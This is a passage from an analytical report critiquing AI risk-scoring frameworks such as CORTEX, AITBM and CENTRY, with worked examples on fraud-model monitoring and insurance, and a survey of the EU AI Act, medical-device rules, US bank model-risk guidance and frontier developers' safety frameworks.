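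The estimate accounts for environmental exposure, in the wider sense, in several places. A system's public reach goes into E. Drift and the attack surface go into T, where they share a weight of 0.10 with bias and explainability. Missing monitoring raises R, and the simulation is supposed to capture volatility. Drift and missing monitoring are counted twice, because "deployment drift" and "lack of monitoring" are also among the 29 failures that the formula scores.

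The formula doesn't measure the adversarial pressure on a particular system. Its likelihood rating is based on how often a type of failure appears in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported failures. Every company therefore gets the same rating of 5 for prompt injection, however often attackers try it on that company's systems.

Muhammad and colleagues say they assigned each of more than 1,200 incidents to one of the groups, but the counts they list add up to 624. Model extraction, missing monitoring and misaligned reinforcement learning have 12 incidents each, but model extraction gets a likelihood of 2 and the other two get 1. With a likelihood of 1, model extraction's score would fall from 0.617 to 0.543.

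### What moves the CORTEX score

For general-purpose AI, E normally ranges from 0.6 to 0.9, and moving across that range changes the score by 0.03. An internal tool and a global public service could therefore get almost the same score if their other ratings matched.

A failure can score well above zero even when its likelihood is rated zero. Muhammad and colleagues give zero likelihood to "feedback loop abuse", in which a system's own outputs distort what it later learns, but it still scores 0.438 because of the other five ratings. Even with those five at the bottom of their default ranges, a zero-likelihood failure would score 0.35, so no failure rated within those ranges can fall into the framework's lowest tier, "Minimal", which covers scores under 0.30.

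The formula for U also works against Muhammad and colleagues' stated aim of making severe combinations of likelihood and impact stand out, because the score rises more slowly as L × I increases. It rises by 0.158 when L × I goes from 0 to 5, but by only 0.014 from 20 to 25. A failure at the top of both scales therefore scores almost the same as one that is a step lower on one scale.

Better governance can raise the risk score. CORTEX assigns a G of 0.85 to 1.00 to organisations whose AI management has been audited by outsiders, while the chat assistant's 0.75 represents low maturity. If a company went through such an audit and its G rose from 0.75 to 0.95, its risk score would increase by 0.03. To offset that, it would have to improve its safeguards enough to lower R from 0.60 to 0.40, the bottom of the default range. This is probably because G combines how strictly regulators treat a use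 with how well a company governs it. Strict regulation should raise the score because it is a sign of a risky use, but good governance should lower it.

### What the simulation measures

For the fifth layer, Muhammad and colleagues recalculated the scores for ten of the failures, using 1,000 random sets of inputs for each. They varied likelihood and impact by up to 10% and drew the other ratings from bell curves with standard deviations between 0.02 and 0.05. For prompt injection, the median score was 0.755, 90% of scores were at or below 0.771, and the standard deviation was 0.012.

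They describe this standard deviation as a measure of volatility, but it follows almost entirely from the ranges they chose. The assumed variation in the five modifiers, combined with their weights, gives

√(0.0045² + 0.003² + 0.005² + 0.003² + 0.006²) ≈ 0.010

The simulated standard deviations range from 0.011 to 0.015, and variation in likelihood and impact accounts for most of the remaining variation. If Muhammad and colleagues had assumed ranges twice as wide, they would have found roughly twice the volatility. The calculation uses no observed error rates, so a model whose error rate has just jumped from 3% to 11% gets the same volatility as one that has stayed at 3% all year.

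The paper's interpretation of the simulation also conflicts with its formula. It describes the score for prompt injection as mildly sensitive to T and R, and the score for discriminatory outcomes as insensitive to all the modifiers, but under the formula, raising T by 0.1 adds 0.01 to every failure's score. The paper also reports that lowering R from 0.60 to 0.55 raised the score for missing monitoring by 0.02 to 0.03 in many runs, but the formula lowers it by 0.0075. Either the simulation used a different formula or the text is wrong.

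### Adding compared with multiplying

The design's largest problem is that it adds factors that multiply in practice. In the excess-error formula for monitoring, the number of harmful changes a year is multiplied by the time it takes to detect and repair each one. Take the company whose model makes 600 extra errors on each day of a harmful change. Suppose its T rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when harmful changes become twice as frequent, and its R rises from 0.4 to 0.7 when detection slows from three days to 30. The other ratings in the table are the same as for prompt injection.

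| Harmful changes a year | Detection delay | Excess errors a year | CORTEX score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 days | 12,000 | 0.716 |
| 8 | 3 days | 24,000 | 0.746 |
| 4 | 30 days | 76,800 | 0.761 |
| 8 | 30 days | 153,600 | 0.791 |

Errors grow almost thirteenfold from the first row to the last, while the score rises by a tenth and stays in the "High" tier. Doubling the number of changes adds 12,000 errors when detection is fast and 76,800 when it is slow, but it adds 0.03 to the score in both cases. By the formula used for attacks under changed conditions, the interaction between the number of changes and detection speed is 64,800 errors, whereas in any plain weighted sum it is zero.

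A sum can represent multiplication if its inputs are logarithms. The base-10 logarithm of 12,000 is 4.08. Doubling the number of changes adds 0.30 and slower detection adds 0.81, which brings the total to 5.19, the logarithm of 153,600. But CORTEX's ratings are not logarithms, so an extra 0.3 on T does not represent any particular ratio.

Another weakness of sums is that an input with no upper limit can outweigh the others. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, call this the dominance problem. The simplest formula they consider for scoring a bank's AI agents multiplies impact by autonomy, then adds half a point for each tool the agent can use. An agent that only reads and indexes documents but has 60 harmless tools scores 2 × 1 + 60 × 0.5 = 32, while an agent that warns staff about breaches of trading limits scores 30.5.

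To correct this, Narayanan and Nagaraj cap the points for tools at 20 and give them a weight of 0.4, with 0.6 for the product of impact and autonomy. The indexer then scores 9.2 and the trading-limit agent 16.4. The cap also introduces a distortion, because four tools that make irreversible payments earn the same 20 points for tools as 60 read-only ones. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested the formula on a simulated inventory of 17 agents, and they say that a real bank would have to calibrate the cap against its own data.

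They also decided to block an agent only if something it depends on has failed, rather than use the score to choose which agents to stop. Their extended score adds 15 points for each failed agent that an agent depends on, directly or indirectly, and 5 for each blocked one. A cut-off on that total could stop an agent that executes trades merely because trading is risky. When the trade-execution agent failed its test in the simulation, their rule blocked the six agents downstream of it and left the other ten running.

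Adding the factors does limit the damage from bad inputs. If five factors are each twice as high as they should be, their product is 32 times too high. A factor wrongly set to zero is worse, because it makes the whole product zero. CORTEX assigns zero likelihood to misplaced trust caused by an interface, based on just two recorded incidents of a kind that few people would think to report. Multiplying would have reduced that risk score to zero. A better fix than addition is to avoid entering zero on so little evidence, as with attacks that have never succeeded in a test.

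### AITBM's multipliers

AITBM is a scoring framework that mostly multiplies. It rates the system itself on 21 measures, including resistance to attack and to distribution shift. It rates the deployment on four: how autonomously the system acts, how exposed it is to untrusted inputs, how far a failure could spread, and how hard a fault would be to fix. A third set of ratings covers the evidence, meaning the model's origin, how thoroughly somebody tested it and how recently. The formula is

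Score = 10 × D × M × [0.15 + 0.85 × (1 − V)] / A

where D is the weighted average of the deployment ratings, V is the strength of the system, and A is confidence in the evidence, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The maximum score is 10. M is a compound multiplier that depends on how many of the four deployment ratings are above 0.75. It is 1.00 for none or one, 1.15 for two, 1.35 for three and 1.60 for all four.

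The multiplier accounts for the fact that a system that is both autonomous and exposed to attackers can be worse than the two ratings indicate separately. But it increases in large steps. For a system with V at 0.7 and A at 0.8, raising all four deployment ratings from 0.75 to 0.76 raises the score from 3.8 to 6.2, which moves the system from the lower-risk tier to the medium one. An assessor could cause that jump without noticing. The multiplier is also the same for every pair of high ratings, although autonomy combined with exposure to attackers is probably more dangerous than autonomy combined with difficulty of repair.

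Poor monitoring multiplies the score in this framework. A monitoring gap caps the evidence's freshness value, and A is the cube root of the product of freshness and two other factors. If the gap halves freshness, the score rises by 26%, so a system at 2.0 goes to 2.5 and one at 6.0 goes to 7.6. This is closer to how harm behaves than CORTEX's fixed addition, but the cube root makes the effect small. Slow detection multiplied the company's excess errors by 6.4, and freshness would have to fall to about 1/260 of its earlier value to raise the score by the same factor.

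Dividing by A can also give the same score to two different problems. A system can score 5 because good evidence shows that it is fairly dangerous, or because nobody has tested it properly. The company should restrict the first system and test the second. AITBM keeps the separate ratings alongside the total, so a reader can tell the two cases apart, but a manager who sees only the total can't.

The framework's description is inconsistent about the minimum score. According to the description, even a perfectly secure system scores about 1.5 because 15% of the risk always remains, but the full formula gives that score only when D × M / A equals 1. For example, a perfectly secure system with a D of 0.2, no multiplier and complete confidence in the evidence scores 0.3.

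AITBM's description gives no author or version number, so it is hard to know who is responsible for the weights or whether they have changed. It also offers little validation. It mentions one case, Finbot, but explains that the 15% was chosen to reproduce that case's known result, so Finbot cannot serve as an independent test of the formula.

### CENTRY's running estimate

In CORTEX and AITBM, somebody has to enter new ratings when conditions change, although AITBM's evidence also loses value with age. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose estimating risk continually from the system's behaviour. They define AI risk as expected harm, in the same way as R(m, s), and divide it approximately into three parts that come from the system's data, its hardware and its model. Nobody can observe these parts directly, so CENTRY infers them by repeating a cycle:

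1. *Surprise* compares what just happened with the forecast. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the event, so an event with a 50% probability has a surprise of 0.7 and one with a 1% probability has 4.6.
2. *Explain* updates the probabilities of four hidden states. One changes quickly and describes the current interaction. The other three change slowly and describe the risk from data, hardware and model, which CENTRY converts into ratings from 0 to 1.
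3. *Learn* adjusts the forecasting model and the policy for intervening.
4. *Predict* forecasts the next interaction.

After the second step, CENTRY can intervene, for example by cutting off an unreliable data source, limiting computing power, switching to a safer model or requiring a person's approval. It bases that decision on the three ratings and not on surprise alone, because an unexpected event may be harmless. Harmful events may also look routine, such as a fraud ring's small donations to charity, which CENTRY, like any monitor without labels, would miss until chargebacks arrived.

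None of the three components covers where and how the system runs. Banerjee and Raju call the division a deliberately restricted first approximation and say that deployment context, human oversight and external tools could be added. For environmental exposure, though, the omission is central. If the invented bank takes over a lender with many student customers, the new errors could reasonably be attributed in CENTRY to training data that contain few students. But if a fraud ring moves over from another bank, the extra risk still has to be assigned to one of the three components, even though none of them has changed.

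Even among the three, behaviour alone may not reveal the cause, because a wrong answer can look the same whether bad data or a bad model produced it. Banerjee and Raju suggest training CENTRY on a database of cases in which experiments, audits or incident investigations support a particular cause. New cases from live use would stay provisional until later evidence confirmed them, so that CENTRY is not trained on its own unconfirmed conclusions.

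The method also assumes that the operator can observe every input and action, has set a limit for each component's risk, and can change the components in some way. A company that rents a model through an API can often choose another model, but it cannot change the supplier's training data or hardware. CENTRY also assumes that component risks change more slowly than the interactions do. This assumption fits a model that ages gradually better than one that the supplier replaces suddenly.

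Among other guarantees, Banerjee and Raju prove that all three risks will stay within their limits for the next T steps with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes that CENTRY's estimates of the chance of a breach are accurate and that interventions can keep those estimates low enough. If the operator divides the permitted chance of failure evenly across the three risks and T steps, each risk's estimated chance of a breach at each step has to stay below δ/(3T). For a 5% chance of any breach in 100 steps, that is one in 6,000.

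To confirm a rate that low, a tester would need about 18,000 independent observations without a breach. The tester also could not simply count breaches, because the component risks are hidden. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that operators would have to establish how accurate the estimates are for each deployment. The guarantee therefore depends on a calibration that is very hard to carry out.

### Testing a score against later harm

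Muhammad and colleagues do not report whether CORTEX scores predict later incidents. Testing this would mean scoring many systems, waiting a year or so, and comparing the scores with the harm that followed. The AUC is one suitable measure, with systems that had a serious incident in place of patients with sepsis.

Such a test needs many systems, because serious incidents are rare. If 10 of 200 systems have one during the year, an AUC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.19, so the score could be barely better than chance. With 100 incidents among 2,000 systems, the margin shrinks to about 0.06. Few companies run that many AI systems, so companies would probably have to pool their records.

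The score should also outperform a simple alternative, such as ranking systems by how many decisions they make. A system that makes more decisions has more chances to fail, and any score that increases with a system's reach will partly reflect this.

The choice of incidents matters as much as their number. Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge that public databases miss many incidents and favour some regions and industries. People are also more likely to hear about the failures of a public chatbot than those of an internal tool. A score that includes public reach could therefore predict which systems get into the database without predicting which do the most harm. CORTEX's likelihood ratings come from the same database, so a fair test would need incidents that happened after the scoring, preferably from insurance claims or companies' own records of losses.

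A useful score may appear to fail if a company adds safeguards to the systems with the highest scores, because those systems may then have fewer incidents than the rest. As with the sepsis models, testers can avoid this by hiding the scores from the people who run the systems for a trial period.

Expected losses can be tested more strictly than CORTEX scores because their amounts can be checked as well as their ranking. A CORTEX score of 0.756 is compatible with a yearly loss of either about $1.8 million or $4 million. An expected loss of $149,000 a month implies about $1.8 million a year. If the bank instead loses $4 million, it has reason to review the estimate, which was badly off unless the bank was very unlucky.

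### Agreement between raters

A score is of little use for comparing systems if it depends on who assigns it. According to AITBM's description, its criteria are concrete enough for two assessors to reach the same score, which is recorded to two decimal places, but the description reports no test of this. Muhammad and colleagues report no test of agreement between assessors for CORTEX either.

The test itself is cheap. Two assessors rate the same systems without consulting each other, and somebody compares the results. The share of identical ratings can mislead, because assessors who use one category most of the time will often agree by chance. Suppose each assessor calls 80 of 100 systems "High" and the other 20 "Moderate", and they agree on 70. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by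 the most there could be:

κ = (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.06

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these assessors hardly agree at all.

For CORTEX, the comparison should cover each input as well as the total, because the total can hide disagreements about exposure (E), which has a small weight. If one assessor rates E at 0.6 and another at 0.9, the two ends of the default range, their totals differ by only 0.03. Near a boundary, even a small disagreement can change the label. Six of the 29 failures score 0.705 for the chat assistant, and lowering E from 0.7 to 0.6 would bring all six to 0.695 and move them from "High" to "Moderate".

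High agreement would still not show that the ratings are right, because two assessors who copy CORTEX's default values for a chat assistant will agree perfectly even if neither has looked at the system.

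## Using the estimate to limit, review, insure and regulate deployment

To act on its expected loss of $149,000 a month, the invented bank must compare it with the loss it will accept. Suppose its managers will accept $120,000 a month while fraud stays at three times its tested level. The model costs $84,925 a month when it works as it did in testing, which leaves about $35,000 for anything that goes wrong. With 3,000 frauds a month at $200 each, every percentage point off the catch rate costs $6,000 a month. The bank's error limit is therefore a 5.8-point fall in the average catch rate, from 90% to about 84%.

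The same $35,000 limits how long a bypass can stay open. At $180,000 a month, bypasses can be open at most 19.5% of the time. If attackers take 20 days on average to find one, the bank has to close it in 4.8 days, compared with 11 now. The bank spends ten of those 11 days waiting for labels, so faster repair alone is not enough. If attackers take nine days, the low end of the plausible range, the bank has 2.2 days to close it.

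Narrowing the operating domain may be easier. Suppose small charitable donations account for four-fifths of the bypass losses. If the bank requires a one-time code for those donations, and the code stops the frauds, the expected loss falls to about $98,000. That is within the limit until the fraud ring finds another kind of payment to exploit.

### Triggers and review dates

The bank can decide in advance how it will respond to bad results:

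| Observation | Response |
|---|---|
| Monthly catch rate below 88% | Investigate the cause |
| Monthly catch rate below 84% | Restrict the model, for example by requiring codes for the affected payments |
| Catch rate drops just after a new version goes live | Roll back to the old version |
| Monthly catch rate below 50% | Shut the model down and use fixed rules |

The 88% trigger gives the bank time to act before it reaches its limit. With 3,000 confirmed frauds, the monthly catch rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of only 0.55 points, so a model that still catches 90% would hardly ever set off the trigger. A bank with hundreds of models might need wider margins to keep the number of alarms manageable.

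Rolling back to the previous version of a model works only if the new version caused the problem. If attackers have changed their methods, the old version is probably just as easy to fool.

When to shut a model down depends on what would replace it. With no fraud detection, the bank would lose $600,000 a month, more than twice the $264,925 it loses when the model catches 60% of frauds. If fixed rules would catch half the frauds and block as many honest payments as the model does, as assumed in the table, replacing the model with them saves money only when the model catches less than 50% of frauds. Much weaker evidence is enough to justify stopping an AI agent that pays customers' bills, because customers can pay the bills themselves.

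Lifting a restriction should require a better result than the one that triggered it. If both thresholds were 84%, chance variation could switch the restriction on and off from month to month.

The limits also go out of date. If fraud grows by 5% a month, after six months the model has to catch about 88% of frauds to keep the loss within $120,000. A bank that still used the 84% limit could exceed its budget without breaking its own rule. It therefore needs to review the limit on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, and sooner after events such as a takeover or a supplier replacing a model.

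### The AI Deployment Authorisation Score

The bank can set its limit in dollars because it knows what a missed fraud costs. For harms without an agreed price, an alternative is to set a separate minimum for each aspect of a system. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a licence based on this idea. The AI Deployment Authorisation Score rates a system for one use in one jurisdiction, from 0 to 100 on five dimensions:

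- risk of harm
- alignment with human goals, professional norms and regulations
- externality, or effects on third parties
- control, or how reliably people can override or stop the system
- auditability, or how completely its records allow others to check it

Saparning's test for approval requires a system to reach the threshold on every dimension. Suppose each threshold is 70, and a system scores 52 on control and 95, 90, 88 and 85 on the others. Its average of 82 would be high enough if only the average counted, but it fails Saparning's test because its control score is below 70, which means people cannot reliably stop it. Saparning would allow a weighted average only for low-risk administrative uses.

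In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's confidence interval also has to exceed the threshold, so approval depends heavily on the amount of test data. Suppose a system's true score is 74 on all five dimensions, and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points. With a 95% interval, a measured score has to reach 75.9 for its lower end to exceed the threshold of 70. The chance of that is about 27% for one dimension and 0.1% for all five, if the measurement errors are independent. With nine times as much test data, the standard error falls to 1 point and the chance of passing on all five rises to 90%.

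In return, the rule makes it much less likely that a bad system passes. With the larger standard error, a system whose true score on one dimension is only 66 would pass a plain threshold on that dimension about 9% of the time, but would pass the stricter rule only about once in 2,000 attempts.

A successful applicant gets a digitally signed certificate with an expiry date and any conditions on use. Regulators can suspend or revoke it after a serious incident, a change beyond the approved scope or the discovery of inaccurate evidence. Saparning writes that a system that drifts out of compliance automatically loses its permission to operate. But someone has to detect the drift first, so detection delay limits this safeguard too.

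The certificate also contains a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from the evidence that changes if anyone alters the evidence. The hash would reveal a change made after filing. Saparning claims that it exposes fake audits, but an audit that was false from the start would still match its hash.

The scoring also needs clearer definitions. Saparning defines the risk dimension as the probability and severity of harm, which suggests that more dangerous systems should score higher, but the approval rule treats high scores as good. Saparning, the sole author, reports no test of the proposal on any system.

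### Readiness states

A system that falls short of its limits does not always have to stop. Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, proposes five states: deployable, restricted, reassessment required, escalated governance and blocked. A system moves between them as its results change. A weighted average supports the classification:

Score = α(1 − D) + β(1 − ΔFPR) + γ(1 − ΔFNR) + δ(1 − S)

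D is how much the model's fairness results differ from one fairness measure to another. ΔFPR and ΔFNR are the gaps between demographic groups in false positive and false negative rates. S is how quickly D changes when the operator moves the model's decision threshold. The four weights add to 1.

Alsayed tested the scheme on a face-recognition model using FairFace, a collection of photographs labelled by race, gender and age. The test compared the original model with one version retrained on batches balanced between groups and another retrained with *focal loss*, which puts more weight on difficult cases.

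| Model | Accuracy | Average miss rate | Gap in miss rates | Score | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 42.9% | 69.4 points | 0.48 | Escalated governance |
| Balanced batches | 79.9% | 40.1% | 42.4 points | 0.71 | Restricted |
| Focal loss | 75.1% | 50.8% | 70.1 points | 0.52 | Reassessment required |

Focal loss made the model less accurate and did not narrow the gaps between groups, but it moved the model to a milder state. This can happen because the formula ignores the overall error rate. A model that was wrong half the time for every group could get a perfect score if the fairness measures did not disagree.

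The published scores do not follow from the formula either. Equal weights give 0.48, 0.67 and 0.50, and no single set of weights reproduces all three published scores. Alsayed assigned the weights by judgement and left testing other weights to future work.

The states also depend heavily on the decision threshold. Alsayed rates thresholds from 0.55 to 0.72 as "reassessment required" and from 0.78 to 0.90 as "deployable", with a narrow "restricted" band between them. A higher threshold can reduce disagreement simply because the system accepts few matches for anyone.

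The paper discusses healthcare but has measurements only for face recognition, and it does not test whether the intermediate states would have prevented harm in live use. Its only author, Alsayed, works for an AI-assurance firm. The idea of intermediate states is still useful, but a company would need to tie them to its own error limits.

### Insurance against underperformance

Some insurers, including the German reinsurer Munich Re, sell cover against an AI model performing worse than promised. Such a policy has to specify what the parties will measure, on which cases, and what result triggers payment.

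Suppose the company in the monitoring example, whose model normally gets 2% of decisions wrong, buys a policy that pays in any month when the measured rate exceeds 3%. If the parties check 1,000 random decisions a month, chance alone would trigger a payment in about 1% of months, so about one year in seven would include at least one. With 3,000 checks, chance would almost never trigger one. The parties also have to agree on who checks the decisions, because the company would gain from finding more errors and the insurer from finding fewer.

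The premium for insuring against drift depends on how often harmful changes happen and how long they last. A policy could pay $5 for every excess error. With four harmful changes a year, each taking three days to detect and two to repair, the model makes 12,000 excess errors a year, so the insurer expects to pay $60,000 in claims. If claims take up 60% of premiums, it has to charge $100,000. If detection took 30 days instead of three, the model would make 76,800 excess errors and the premium would rise to $640,000. At either premium, the company pays more on average than it gets back in claims, so insurance makes most sense against losses that it could not survive.

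Past averages can mislead an insurer, because a steady model and one that is gradually getting worse can have the same average error rate this year. If both owners pay the same premium, the owner of the worsening model has more reason to buy the policy.

Insurance also costs more when customers share a supplier. Suppose an insurer has 100 customers, each with a 10% chance of a $1 million claim. Expected claims are $10 million whether or not the customers' failures are related. If the failures are independent, the total will rarely exceed $20 million. But if all the customers rent the same model and always fail together, the insurer has a 10% chance of owing $100 million. It needs far more capital to cover that possibility, which raises the premium.

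An insurance policy can also tie its payout to the wrong measure. When fraud tripled at the hypothetical bank, the expected loss nearly doubled but the catch rate stayed at 90%, so a policy based on the catch rate would have paid nothing.

Saparning predicts that insurance will be the strongest way to enforce deployment standards, because a company that cannot get insured may be unable to operate. That would require insurers to demand the certificate, and the paper gives no example of one doing so. An insurer also cannot calculate an expected loss from five scores out of 100 alone, so it would still need claims records to set a price. Insurers seldom publish those records in enough detail for outsiders to check how drift affects premiums.

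### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes duties on providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or sell them under their own name. High-risk systems include models that assess people's creditworthiness, but the Act makes an exception for models that detect financial fraud. These duties would therefore not apply to the invented bank's fraud model.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a provider to manage risk throughout a system's life. The provider has to consider both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce the risks until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It also has to test the system against measures and probabilistic thresholds that it sets itself beforehand, since the article doesn't specify any numbers.

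Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. It covers faults and inconsistencies in the system's environment, as well as attacks such as data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. These duties cover all three parts of environmental exposure, although the Act does not use the term. Providers also have to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but a single figure could hide differences as large as those between hospitals using Epic's sepsis model.

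The European Commission's *Article 72*, the official text as of July 2026, requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The effort should be proportionate to the system's risks, and the analysis must include interactions with other AI systems where relevant. Some of the data may come from deployers, the organisations that use the system. Providers will often depend on deployers because a hospital or lender usually finds out whether the system's outputs were correct before the provider does.

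The EU has postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 9 and 15. According to the law firm Steptoe, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to the systems in Annex I, which covers products with their own EU safety laws. In its *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the European Commission also expects the main stages to be complete by August 2028.

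Under *Article 113*, which sets the dates, the postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 72 is in a different chapter, so its monitoring duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It has little practical effect yet, because the postponed rules include those that define a high-risk system. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for monitoring plans, which could leave providers only three months before the first deadline. The original Act set a deadline of February 2026 for a binding template.

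### Medical devices

Medical-device rules deal more directly with models that change after approval. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test each one, and their possible benefits and risks. Once the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, it could retrain a sepsis model on data from recent patients if the plan covers this and the new version passes the agreed tests.

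In the EU, Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report statistically significant increases in certain incidents, even if no single incident is serious. The manufacturer must choose the statistical method and the observation period in advance. If it expects ten such incidents a month, chance alone will produce 17 or more in about 3% of months. But manufacturers can detect an increase only in incidents that somebody notices and reports, and a missed diagnosis may not look like a device failure.

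### Bank supervision

A letter known as SR 11-7 was the main US guidance on banks' models for 15 years, until the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued the same guidance, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinds the earlier version for the banks the OCC supervises.

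The guidance expects banks to test a model before its first use in most cases, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and monitor it as products, clients and market conditions change. If results go outside the bank's own performance thresholds, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model. A bank that urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The same principles apply to models from outside suppliers, even when the suppliers keep the code and data secret.

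This guidance uses "exposure" to mean how much a model's output matters to the bank's decisions, which the bank can measure by portfolio size. That is closer to the loss term in R(m, s) than to environmental exposure. The guidance's list of changes to monitor omits attackers, which is a serious gap for a fraud model.

The guidance is also not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. It would cover a large bank's fraud model but not a customer-service chatbot that uses generative AI. The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) mentions that the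 regulators plan to request information on generative and agentic AI.

### Monitoring guidance from NIST

Legal duties to monitor are hard to meet without agreed methods. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It says best practices and validated methods are still at an early stage, and reports that practitioners repeatedly called for more guidance.

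Monitoring can be divided into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Drift comes under functionality and attacks under security. If a company assigns these to different teams, neither may notice that a change in customers has made an attack more effective, so the teams need to share their results.

The report lists monitoring frequency as an open question. A company can still calculate an interval for its own system from the cost of a check and the cost of delay, but a regulator could not apply that interval to every system.

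### Frontier developers' safety frameworks

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, 12 developers of the most capable general-purpose models also published their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these documents on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

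One criterion covered whether a company tracks changes outside the model that affect risk, such as changes in attackers' skills or the falling cost of getting dangerous help from a model. Ten of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. Google DeepMind scored 50% because its framework takes account of information beyond the model, including the company's progress in speeding up AI research. Meta scored 25% for recognising that money may become less of an obstacle to misuse.

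Risk can rise even if the model stays the same. Suppose an attacker has $1,000 to spend on independent attempts, each of which costs $1 and has a 0.01% chance of success. The attacker has about a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once. If the cost per attempt falls to ten cents, that chance rises to about 63%, but a company that tests only the model would not detect the increase.

None of the companies scored above 10% for setting measurable limits on how often safeguards against misuse may fail. Stelling and colleagues suggest, for example, a 1% limit on the success rate of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model break its rules. Such a limit would mean little unless the company also stated what kind of attacker it assumes and how many attempts that attacker gets.

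The triggers for stopping are also weak. Four companies shared the highest score, 50%, for commitments to halt development when safeguards are inadequate. Meta's commitment applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a threat, and xAI says it "may" temporarily shut a system down. Anthropic and OpenAI have clauses that let them consider competitors' practices when judging whether their own safeguards are adequate, so one company's weaker standards could lower another's.

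These scores measure written commitments, and a company's actual practice may be better or worse. They also involve judgement, although several researchers reviewed each one. SaferAI, which produced the assessment, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for a version of its framework that the company replaced in February 2026.

Vague wording also affects enforcement. California's SB-53 law requires large developers to publish such frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a framework says only that the company "may" shut down a dangerous system, a regulator would struggle to fine the company for leaving it running.
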